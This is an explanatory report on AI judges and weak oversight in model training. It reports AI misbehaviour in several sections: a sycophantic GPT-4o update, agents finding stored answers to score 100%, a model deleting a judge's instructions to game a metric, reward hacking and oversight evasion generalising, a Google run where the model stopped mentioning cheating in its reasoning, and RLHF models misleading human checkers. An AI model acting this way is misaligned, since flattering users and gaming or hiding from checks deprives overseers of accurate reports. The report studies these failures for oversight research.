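A judge's access to information may matter more than which model does the judging. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), the most expensive of three AI judges cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. On a test of whether statements matched their source, the worst judge with access to the source reached a balanced accuracy of 0.775, compared with 0.587 for the best judge without it, where 0.5 is chance.

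Kumar and colleagues also had a model revise its answers using a judge's feedback. When the judge did not have the instructions, the share of instructions that the answers satisfied fell from 84% to 70%, and each further round made it worse. Telling the model to revise without any feedback raised the share to 87%, and giving it an accurate list of faults raised it to 90%. The model was not being trained, but the example shows that acting on bad oversight can be worse than having none. Giving a judge the right documents may also be a cheap improvement, since it costs much less than hiring an expert.

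### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure in a released product began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI started withdrawing the update four days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. These ratings cost almost nothing and are often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

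Several layers of testing did not stop the release. The new model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small share of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Such trials rely partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in training, so the trial shared a weakness with the training signal.

The most careful judges were the experienced OpenAI staff who talk to each new model before its release. Some of them reported that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of a few subjective impressions when all its measurements were positive. It released the update, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

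The episode fits the displacement argument closely. Cheap user ratings diluted a better training signal, the tests could not detect the loss, and OpenAI gave the cheap measurements more weight than its experts' judgement. It is weaker evidence that the user ratings caused the sycophancy, because OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and did not publish results for a version trained without the ratings. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, which is compatible with the later account but less specific.

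The episode is also evidence against the premise that pipelines built on cheap labels are hard to reverse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, and give more weight to hands-on testing. Reversal was easy because the company still had the previous model and the fault was obvious to millions of people within days, but a subtler fault might have lasted much longer.

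### Ways around automatic checks

AI judges and users can both be swayed, so a developer might prefer checks that run as ordinary programs. A program that compares a final answer with the correct one does not reward length or flattery. DeepSeek avoided reward models in mathematics and code partly for this reason.

Wahi came to a similar view after running systems that automatically rewrite an AI model's instructions to raise its score. The systems reviewed contracts, checked legal compliance and assessed code. Wahi now uses AI judges only as advisers, so a mechanical check can overrule them, but they cannot overrule it.

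The same report describes how such checks can fail. In one case, agents scored 100% on a test by finding a stored copy of the answers, when their true success rate was 68%. In another, an AI judge rated code from 1 to 5, and a second model rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference scores. The second model deleted the instructions, and the judge then produced text without any ratings. The testing program recorded a 3 whenever it found no rating. Because 3 was close to the average reference score, the typical error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the program selected the empty instructions as the best version.

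In both cases the fault was in the surrounding software, which let the agents reach the answers and counted a missing rating as a 3. No judge was fooled. Automatic checks may therefore still be easy to bypass, even though they are hard to fool. Wahi's evidence comes from one developer's systems, with 9 to 100 test cases in each set, so it shows what can go wrong more reliably than how often.

### Cheating that carries over to other tasks

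Evidence suggests that reward hacking can spread beyond the task where a model learned it. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which reinforcement learning taught language models to exploit flaws in their training tasks. The models applied what they had learned to new tasks, and other models could learn it from them. The models exploited flaws more often as their real abilities improved.

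The forum post *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes a related experiment. After a model was fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking that did only minor harm, its rate of successful hacking on tasks where hacking caused serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. Fine-tuning on tasks without oversight also raised the rate at which it evaded oversight on tasks that had it, from 23% to 50%. The effect was greater in GPT-4.1 than in its smaller version.

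These numbers warrant some caution because the tasks were artificial and similar in structure, so a model did not have to generalise very far. The experiment also taught reward hacking directly, whereas a model in ordinary training has to discover it. Still, the results give developers a reason to care about small exploits. A weak judge that lets a model pad its answers or skip part of a task might be teaching it a broader habit of satisfying the check instead of the request.

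*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That would be evidence against the idea that more capable models inevitably exploit their judges more. But measured cheating can also fall because a model has become better at hiding it, as happened in a training run at Google.

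### Training on written reasoning at Google

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check whether a model is taking shortcuts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which this reasoning affected the model's reward. If mentioning a shortcut lowers the reward, a model can either stop taking shortcuts or stop mentioning them.

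This model did the second. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the report's figures.

| Change over the course of training | Result |
|---|---|
| Terms related to reward hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of how often the model cheated, unmentioned cheating roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). To a developer who monitored only the reasoning, cheating would have appeared to fall by more than half.

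Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning no longer affected the reward. The model in that run kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that training on the reasoning made the model stop mentioning them in the first run. The first run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect may differ in full-scale training. Still, the result is a reason not to reward or penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer who follows this rule can use the reasoning to check a weak judge, but has to avoid using that check as another training signal.

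## Which safety properties can be lost in the switch?

Replacing human raters with AI judges can make mistakes harder to catch even if measured quality stays the same. Human raters may make different mistakes from the model in training, and they have no hidden connection to it. They may also notice dangers that the instructions don't mention and object when the instructions are wrong. Average scores barely reflect these safeguards. But human raters may never have provided much of this protection.

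### Independence of errors

An overseer can catch a model's mistakes only if it doesn't make the same ones. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much the mistakes of different language models overlap. They started from an existing measure,

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose each model is right 90% of the time. By chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5, and each model makes more than half of the other's mistakes. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability that each model gives to each answer.

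In one experiment, nine AI judges marked other models' answers to 8,707 difficult exam questions without being given the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that were more similar to themselves, even after a statistical correction for those models' accuracy. For example, a Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, even though the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51%, compared with 41% for the Qwen model).

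A judge from another company is not necessarily independent. Among 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. If this continues, independent AI judges will become harder to find as models improve. But the evidence is correlational, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to others without also changing its abilities.

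More recent judges show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies. Each chose the better of two answers 91–93% of the time on a standard test, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the three were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. A larger panel that also included weaker models reached 71%.

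Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels. If a label is wrong, three accurate judges will all disagree with it, which counts as a shared error. This affects the best judges most, because they make few errors of their own.

People make more varied mistakes than AI judges, though their mistakes are far from independent. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were equivalent to between four and six independent votes, compared with about two for nine AI judges on the same questions. The comparison somewhat favors people, because the majority view of 100 human annotators defined the correct answers.

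### Judges that favour their own text

If a judge overrates its own text, training a model on its judgments will reinforce the judge's habits. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested for this bias in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) by having GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then compare the summaries.

The researchers could detect models' bias toward their own summaries without human ratings. Suppose GPT-4 is 70% confident that its summaries are better than GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 is 60% confident of the opposite. The two add to 130%, so at least one model must be overrating its own summaries. The total exceeded 100% for every pair of models.

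GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own text, the versions that recognised it better also preferred it more strongly. In another test, the researchers labelled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. On one of two news datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary labelled with their own name.

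Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, offered a simpler explanation for much of this apparent self-preference. A model that can't solve a problem is usually also bad at judging solutions to it, so it may choose its own wrong answer because it is guessing. To check, they replaced the judge's inferior answer with an inferior answer from another model. On a set of everyday requests, Llama 3.1 8B had given its own inferior answers an average 39.1% chance of being better, only 6.8 percentage points more than it gave to inferior answers from other models. For Gemma 2 9B, the difference was 22.9 points. About half of the earlier results they re-examined were no longer statistically significant after this comparison.

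Later studies still disagree about whether LLM judges favour their own work. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten recent judges and found that their apparent self-preference disappeared once controls were applied. In the raw scores, Kimi K2.6 rated its own work 1.09 points above that of others, while one Qwen model rated its own 0.90 points below. In contrast, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names did almost nothing to reduce this bias, and the judges also favoured other models from their own family.

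Both findings could be correct. A model includes in its answers whatever it treats as important, so it can rank those answers highly without recognising them as its own. For training, the cause matters mainly because it determines the remedy. A developer whose judge favours its own style should switch to a judge from another model family. If the judge can't tell which answer is right, the developer needs a more capable judge or a reference answer.

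### Separation of trainer and trainee

An overseer is separate from the model in training if its judgements carry only information about the quality of the model's outputs. A human rater who loves cats is unlikely to pass that preference on to the model while checking its arithmetic. An AI judge with the same preference might pass it on if the judge is built on the same model as the one in training.

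In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a language model can pass on a trait through data that seems to have nothing to do with it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers.
3. A program discards any output that contains anything except numbers.
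4. The researchers fine-tune a student model on the remaining lists.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it sometimes answers that it loves cats.

The effect requires the teacher and student to start from the same pretrained model, as *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tried to pass a preference for cats, dogs or tigers between Qwen and OLMo models and found no transfer in either direction.

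In these experiments the student learned from text that the teacher had written. A judge supplies much less information, but Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, found that its preferences can be enough. A neutral student wrote five continuations of each number list, and a judge built on the same model scored them:

score = log P(numbers, if told to love cats) − log P(numbers, if told nothing about cats).

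The highest-scoring list became the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring one the rejected answer. Training on these pairs increased the student's preference for the judge's animal, and swapping the labels reduced it. The effect was weaker for pandas than for cats and lions. A second round of training strengthened the effect in some cases.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) extended this to ordinary reinforcement learning. Student models with between one and two billion parameters wrote invented words or numbers, and a judge built on the same model scored their output. The researchers compared runs that differed only in which animal the judge preferred. In 17 of 46 valid set-ups, the student moved measurably towards its judge's animal. When they removed the part of the score that depended on the animal from two of these set-ups, the effect disappeared, which is good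 evidence that the scores caused it.

The shifts were small, changing the relative odds of the two animals' names by about 7% on average. The animals that the students named changed in only two set-ups, possibly by chance. Kim and Choi also tried judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers. These preferences had a measurable effect in seven of twelve set-ups, though in some of them the student moved away from the judge's preference. In four, the effect showed in the student's answers.

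Both experiments scored the student's text by the probability that the judge assigned to it, whereas most AI judges write a verdict or a grade. Magistrali and colleagues have only preliminary results for judges that answer in words.

Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning fragile. They found it when they trained a small set of added parameters, a common shortcut known as LoRA, but not when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9% without one. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reproduced the effect reliably in some models but found essentially none in Ministral.

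Developers can probably avoid the problem by choosing a judge with a different base model. Kim and Choi found no transfer in any of their set-ups when the judge came from another model family. But a developer's own model is often the most convenient judge, and using it keeps data inside the company. A developer who looked only at measured quality would have no reason to choose a different base model, since Lee and colleagues improved an assistant with a judge that started as the same model.

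### Rare and severe failures

Suppose an assistant produces 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are dangerous. An AI judge catches 90% of the dangerous outputs and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 1,998 | 2,088 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 97,902 | 97,912 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 2,088 flags, or about 4%, are correct. If training penalises every flagged output, it will mostly penalise harmless answers, and the assistant may learn to avoid whole subjects instead of just the harmful answers.

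The judge is still right about 98% of the outputs. A judge that never flagged anything would be right about 99.9% of them, so a developer who chose between the two by average agreement would pick the one that catches nothing. Agreement would also fall by less than 0.05 percentage points if the judge caught only 45 of the dangerous outputs instead of 90. A developer could therefore switch to a judge that misses far more dangerous outputs without seeing any difference on an ordinary test.

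The judge is still a valuable filter. An expert who needs five minutes per output could check every flagged output in 174 hours, compared with over 8,000 hours for the full set. But the expert would never see the ten dangerous outputs that the judge missed. A random check of 1,000 unflagged outputs would have about a 10% chance of including any of them.

Whether more labels would help depends on why the judge missed those ten. If it has a 10% chance of missing any dangerous output, and each check is independent, three checks would reduce the expected number of misses from 10 to 0.1 but produce about 5,900 false alarms. But if the judge always misses a certain kind of output, such as a dangerous instruction hidden in a long table, running it again won't help. Other judges may miss it too. In Kohli's tests, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 questions, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those.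 If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

The same arithmetic applies to human raters, and people who checked summaries without a time limit still missed over half of the critical errors. But a careful person may notice a fault that nobody listed in advance, as OpenAI's testers did when GPT-4o's new behaviour felt slightly off. An AI judge with a fixed rubric has less opportunity to do this, unless the developer also asks it to report anything unusual.

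### Noticing and objecting to a bad signal

Disagreement between human raters is a useful warning that a question is ambiguous or the instructions are unclear, and disagreement between AI judges is a poor substitute for it. Kohli compared the two on questions that 100 people had answered and found a correlation of only 0.30. A developer who treats agreement between AI judges as a sign that a question is clear will overlook many questions that divide people. Having the judges reason in writing before they answered made their mistakes more alike and reduced their accuracy as a panel from 72.0% to 69.2%.

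Human raters can also ask what an instruction means, refuse to follow it, or tell someone outside the company. Much of what is publicly known about OpenAI's Project Lily comes from contractors and documents that reached a journalist. An AI judge may comment on its instructions if the developer asks, but outsiders will learn of those comments only if the developer publishes them.

In practice, most raters have little power to object, and many don't know what system they are training. The developer also remains responsible after switching to AI judges, because it chooses the judges and writes or approves their instructions.

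Raters and AI judges also apply different people's values. The tastes of OpenAI's 40 contractors shaped its early assistants, while a small team at Anthropic chose the principles in *Constitutional AI*. Neither group represented the people who would use the assistant. Anyone could read and criticise the principles, which isn't possible with the values behind thousands of individual rankings. But to find out how an AI judge interprets a principle, someone has to compare the judge's decisions with it.

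### Did human feedback ever have these properties?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training on human feedback makes a model's mistakes harder for people to detect. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories, using reward models that had learned from human judgements. They trained another to write programs and rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked code with a few simple tests of their own.

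They then hired people to check the outputs, giving them three minutes per answer and ten per program. These checkers did not supply the rewards. The table shows the share of wrong outputs that the checkers accepted as correct.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
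| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the model's outputs were hardly more accurate, but human evaluators approved of them more often. The model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent about as long on the outputs as before, so carelessness doesn't explain the higher approval.

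ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* found serious problems in the experiment's code. The code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer, and it gave the reward models no story text. The model therefore had little chance to learn the right answers, but it could still learn to sound right. The critics repeated the training with the general reward model, but supplied the full stories, used a newer model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking.

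The newer model did not hack its reward even when the critics shortened the stories again, so the missing text may not explain everything. The critics also did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model, for which the code had cut short only about a third of the prompts. Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as realistic, because people with little time can't check a long text either. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that training against a judge without the necessary information can make errors more persuasive, but weak evidence that RLHF usually does so. The critics accept that rewarding human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

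Human approval has other known weaknesses. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people accepted flawed answers that were assertive, sycophantic or long. This tendency may also help explain the GPT-4o episode.

Experts with enough time also disagree with one another. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 business experts wrote 413 tasks based on real cases and evaluated six AI models' answers. Evaluating all the answers to one task took about five hours. The experts' rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.34, so two experts put a given pair of answers in the same order about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They agreed about 72% of the time when the ranking came from a checklist of specific requirements.

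Despite this disagreement, the ratings gave a clear ranking of the six models when averaged over all the tasks, and about 150 tasks would have been enough. In a smaller test, experts who did not know who had written each answer preferred a human expert's answer to every model's in 74% of cases.

AI feedback also has safety advantages. A developer can change a principle, have the same judge relabel the same answers, and see what difference the change makes, whereas new human labels would differ partly because of noise. AI judges also spare people from reading large amounts of abusive or disturbing text, and in the comparison by Lee and colleagues, training on AI labels produced a more harmless assistant than training on human labels did. A developer may therefore have good reasons to prefer AI judges for harmful content even if they cost as much as people.

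| Property | Evidence that the switch can lose it | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | Leading AI judges often make the same mistakes, even across companies | People share mistakes too, and some apparent errors may be faulty reference labels |
| Neutrality towards its own text | Judges rate their own answers higher than outside judges do | About half of the earlier results lost significance under a fairer test |
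| Separation of trainer and trainee | Traits can pass through numbers, preference labels and scores | The effects are fragile, and none appeared when the judge came from another model family |
| Coverage of rare, severe failures | Average agreement hides missed dangers, and unanimous AI judges can be wrong | Human raters also miss serious errors, and AI judges can search far more outputs |
| Noticing a bad signal | Disagreement between AI judges is a poor guide to disagreement between people | People accept persuasive or flattering mistakes |
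| Accountability | Human raters can question instructions or speak publicly | Many raters have little power, while written principles are open to inspection |

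## Can a little strong oversight correct a lot of weak oversight?

A developer who can afford a few hundred expert labels can use them to measure a cheap judge's error, then subtract that error from the judge's scores on everything else. This works well for evaluating an assistant. It is harder to use in training, because the expert labels cover answers that the assistant may stop writing as training changes it.

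### Subtracting the judge's error

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a general version of this method. To estimate an average, it takes three steps:

1. A cheap judge scores a large number of outputs, N, and the developer averages the scores.
2. Experts label a random sample of n other outputs, and the judge scores those too.
3. The developer works out the judge's average error on the sample and subtracts it from the first average.

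Writing g for the judge's score and h for the expert's,

estimate = mean of g over the N outputs − mean of (g − h) over the n outputs.

Suppose an AI judge approves 60% of 20,000 answers, and both the judge and experts check another 200. The judge approves 118 of the 200 and the experts approve 106, because the judge wrongly approves 20 and wrongly rejects 8. The judge therefore approves 12 more answers than the experts in this sample, or 6 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 54%.

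The 95% margin of error for the corrected estimate is

1.96 × √[Var(g − h)/n + Var(g)/N].

| Method | Estimate | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 60% | ±0.7 |
| 200 expert labels alone | 53% | ±6.9 |
| Judge corrected by the experts | 54% | ±5.2 |

The judge's margin of error is misleadingly narrow because it leaves out the judge's bias. After the correction, about 98% of the variance comes from the 200 expert labels, so adding more AI labels would barely reduce it.

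The idea is older than AI judges. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) showed that the prediction-powered inference (PPI) formula for estimating an average is identical to one survey statisticians have used since the 1970s.

It also depends on conditions that a hurried developer can easily break (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026, *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*). The expert sample has to come from the same population as the other outputs. If experts skip the answers they find hardest, even the average of their own labels will be wrong. The judge must also be independent of the expert labels. A developer who adjusts the judge's prompt until it does well on the 200 expert-labeled answers, then measures its error on the same answers, will make the judge look more accurate than it is. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping.

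### What the correction is worth

Plain subtraction can give a worse estimate than the expert labels alone if the judge is poor, because it adds the judge's random errors. *PPI++* (2023) fixed this by choosing a weight between 0, which ignores the judge, and 1, which applies the full correction. In the example, the best weight is about 0.73, which narrows the margin from 5.2 points to 4.8.

With the best weight and unlimited cheap scores, n expert labels are worth

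n / (1 − r²)

expert labels without a judge, where r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts'. The judge's scores account for a share r² of the variation in the experts' scores, so the experts have to settle only the rest.

| Correlation r | Value of one expert label | Value of 200 expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 392 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 556 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 1,053 |
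| 0.95 | 10.3 | 2,051 |

However many scores an uncorrected judge gives, they can be only as accurate as a fixed number of expert labels. Correction removes that limit, but it only multiplies the effective number of expert labels the developer has bought. Halving the margin of error still takes four times as many expert labels.

### Judges no better than the model they judge

High correlations are hard to reach when the model under evaluation is as good as the judge. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved a limit for yes-or-no scores, such as whether an answer is correct or safe. If the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are, then r² is at most one half, and the judge's scores can at most double the value of the expert labels. No other unbiased method using the same kind of random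 samples can do better.

To see why, suppose 850 of 1,000 answers are acceptable and 150 are bad, and three judges each agree with the experts 85% of the time. Each judge then makes 150 mistakes.

| Judge's mistakes | Share approved | Bias (points) | Value of one expert label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves all 150 bad answers | 100% | +15 | 1.0 |
| Approves 75 bad answers, rejects 75 good ones | 85% | 0 | 1.2 |
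| Rejects 150 good answers | 70% | −15 | 1.7 |

The agreement rate measures how often a judge makes mistakes but not their direction, so a judge with 85% agreement could be biased by up to 15 percentage points either way. GPT-4 agreed with experts at about this rate on MT-Bench, a set of conversations for comparing chatbots.

Experts can measure a judge's bias and subtract it, so bias does not limit the correction. The third judge is badly biased, but it is the most useful of the three because it finds every bad answer. The unbiased judge misses half of them, and the first judge gives no information because it approves everything. For judges like the third, the value of an expert label is exactly twice the model's accuracy, so it approaches 2 only when the model is nearly perfect.

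Bias can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge would answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right and ten more, while model B gets all 100 right. If the judge marks them against its own answers, A scores 90%, because it matches the judge on those 80 and on ten mistakes. B scores only 80%, because it loses a mark wherever the judge is wrong. In the worst case, a developer relying on a judge with 85% agreement could be sure of ranking two models correctly only if their true scores differed by more than 30 points.

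The limit held up well in tests. On the MMLU exam questions, the value of an expert label stayed below 2 except when the leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. It also stayed below 2 for all six models on MT-Bench. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts always raised the value, to slightly above 2 for one model that was 5% less accurate than the judge.

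Dorner and colleagues' limit applies to measuring a model's average score, not to what expert labels can achieve in training. Their proof for all unbiased methods covers only yes-or-no scores. For judges that give probabilities, they proved the limit only for prediction-powered inference. The limit also loosens when judging is easier than doing the task. A judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model could in principle make each expert label as useful as up to 20 labels without the judge. A company that uses its best model to evaluate a cheaper one may therefore save a lot of expert time, but will save much less when evaluating the best model.

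Accepting a little bias can reduce error further. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a judge catches failures and how often it raises false alarms, and restricted both rates to a plausible range based on the expert labels. This reduced the squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% when they also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when there were few expert labels. Another option is to divide one budget among several judges with different prices. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) does this, and moves spending to the more expensive judges as the budget grows, much like the regimes that Mallen and Belrose found in training.

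### Correcting the training loss

A developer can apply the same subtraction to training. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, adapted it to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains an assistant on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. DPO treats

β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

as the reward for answer y, where π is the assistant in training, π₀ is the version it started from, and β is a constant. Let u be the first answer's reward minus the second's. The loss, ℓ, is −log σ(u) if the label favours the first answer and −log σ(−u) if it favours the second.

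In the corrected method, an AI judge labels a large set of pairs. It also labels a smaller set that people have already labelled, which reveals its mistakes. Training then minimises

mean of ℓ(AI label) over the AI-labelled pairs − mean of w × [ℓ(AI label) − ℓ(human label)] over the human-labelled pairs.

The weight w adjusts for differences between the two sets. It measures how much more likely the source of the AI-labelled answers was to produce a given pair than the source of the human-labelled answers.

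If the person and the judge agree on a pair, the bracket is zero. If the judge picks the first answer and the person picks the second, the bracket is −u. The correction then adds w × u to the loss, so training lowers u and moves the assistant towards the person's choice.

This differs from adding human labels to the AI ones. Suppose the AI judge always prefers the longer of two equally accurate answers, and people always prefer the shorter. If people provide 20% of the labels, the other 80% still favor the longer answer, and the assistant learns to write longer answers. With the corrected loss and matching sets of pairs, the two terms based on AI labels cancel on average, leaving only the loss based on the human labels.

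Xia and colleagues tested this with three deliberately biased judges. One favoured the first of two film review continuations, one favoured longer summaries of Reddit posts, and one favoured dialogue to which its own model assigned a high probability. The judges agreed with the trusted labels only 63% to 67% of the time. Trusted labels made up 20% of the total. The table gives win rates against the starting model for film reviews, and against the dataset's own texts for the other tasks.

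| Task and evaluator | Labels simply mixed | Corrected loss | All labels trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, sentiment model | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Summaries, GPT-6 Luna | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Dialogue, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| Dialogue, GPT-6 Luna | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

The correction closed 29% to 55% of the gap between mixed and fully trusted labels. The differences on dialogue are small compared with the margins of error of 1.8 to 1.9 points, which don't include variation between training runs.

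Correcting the loss sometimes helped as much as using more trusted labels. On summaries, with Claude Haiku 5.5 as the judge, the corrected method scored 73.4% with 10% trusted labels, while simple mixing scored 72.5% with 30%. With GPT-6 Luna as the judge, the two scored about the same, and the correction had almost no benefit when only 5% of the labels were trusted.

In these experiments, Claude Haiku 5.5 stood in for human labelers on summaries and dialogue, and a sentiment model did so on film reviews. The results are good evidence that a small set of labels from one source can correct a large set from another, but weaker evidence about human labels, which are noisier than a single model's.

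A better judge also reduces the need for human labels. In Xia and colleagues' theoretical bound, the error from the human sample depends on how often the judge disagrees with people, divided by the number of human labels. So halving the disagreement rate improves this part of the bound as much as doubling the number of labels.

### When the assistant moves away from the labelled answers

The human-labelled pairs must cover every kind of answer the correction is meant to address. If none of them contains an invented reference, they can't show that the judge overrates answers with invented references, however heavily the pairs are weighted.

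Rare examples are a problem too. Suppose one kind of answer makes up 1% of 1,000 human-labelled answers, but training makes it 40% of what the assistant writes. To represent the new assistant, each of those ten labels needs a weight of 40, while the other 990 need a weight of about 0.6. The usual measure of effective sample size is

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / 16,364 ≈ 61.

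The developer paid for 1,000 labels but now has the equivalent of 61, and most of the correction rests on ten of them.

In Xia and colleagues' corrected DPO, the weights stay fixed during training because the AI-labelled pairs come from the starting model and the trusted pairs come from existing datasets. The researchers also built an online version, in which the assistant writes new answers as it trains and the weights change with it. They kept each weight between 0.8 and 1.25, far from the 40 in the example, to stop a few labels from dominating. The results were mixed. On summaries, the online version scored higher than its uncorrected counterpart with Claude Haiku 5.5 as the evaluator (69.8% to 65.6%), but lower with GPT-6 Luna (67.0% to 67.7%). Allowing a wider range of weights lowered its scores with both evaluators.

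Reinforcement learning against a weak judge can make an assistant's answers very different from its old ones, so a lasting correction will probably require new expert labels throughout training.

### Sending selected outputs to people

Random sampling spends much of the experts' time on cases where the judge was already right. An alternative is to send people only the cases where the judge is likely to be wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested this at Microsoft on preferences about dialogue and summaries:

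1. GPT-4o labels all the pairs.
2. A reward model trains on those labels.
3. The researchers rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model supports GPT-4o's choice.
4. People label pairs near the bottom of the ranking, where the support is weak or negative.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each counted four times, and on the AI labels with the strongest support. The process then repeats.

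The method relies on the reward model learning the judge's usual pattern, so that labels that break it stand out. At the very bottom of the ranking, where the reward model's scores strongly contradict GPT-4o's labels, the researchers reverse the labels without further review.

| | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of GPT-4o's labels | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy after selected human labels | 89.6% | 88.0% |
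| Share of pairs that people labelled | 6% | 7% |
| Win rate after training, AI labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Win rate, randomly chosen human labels added | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Win rate, selected human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Win rate, all human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |

On dialogue, each selected label raised accuracy about 16 times as much as a randomly chosen one, and on summaries about 5 times as much. Even 6% of a dataset of 161,000 pairs is nearly 10,000 labels.

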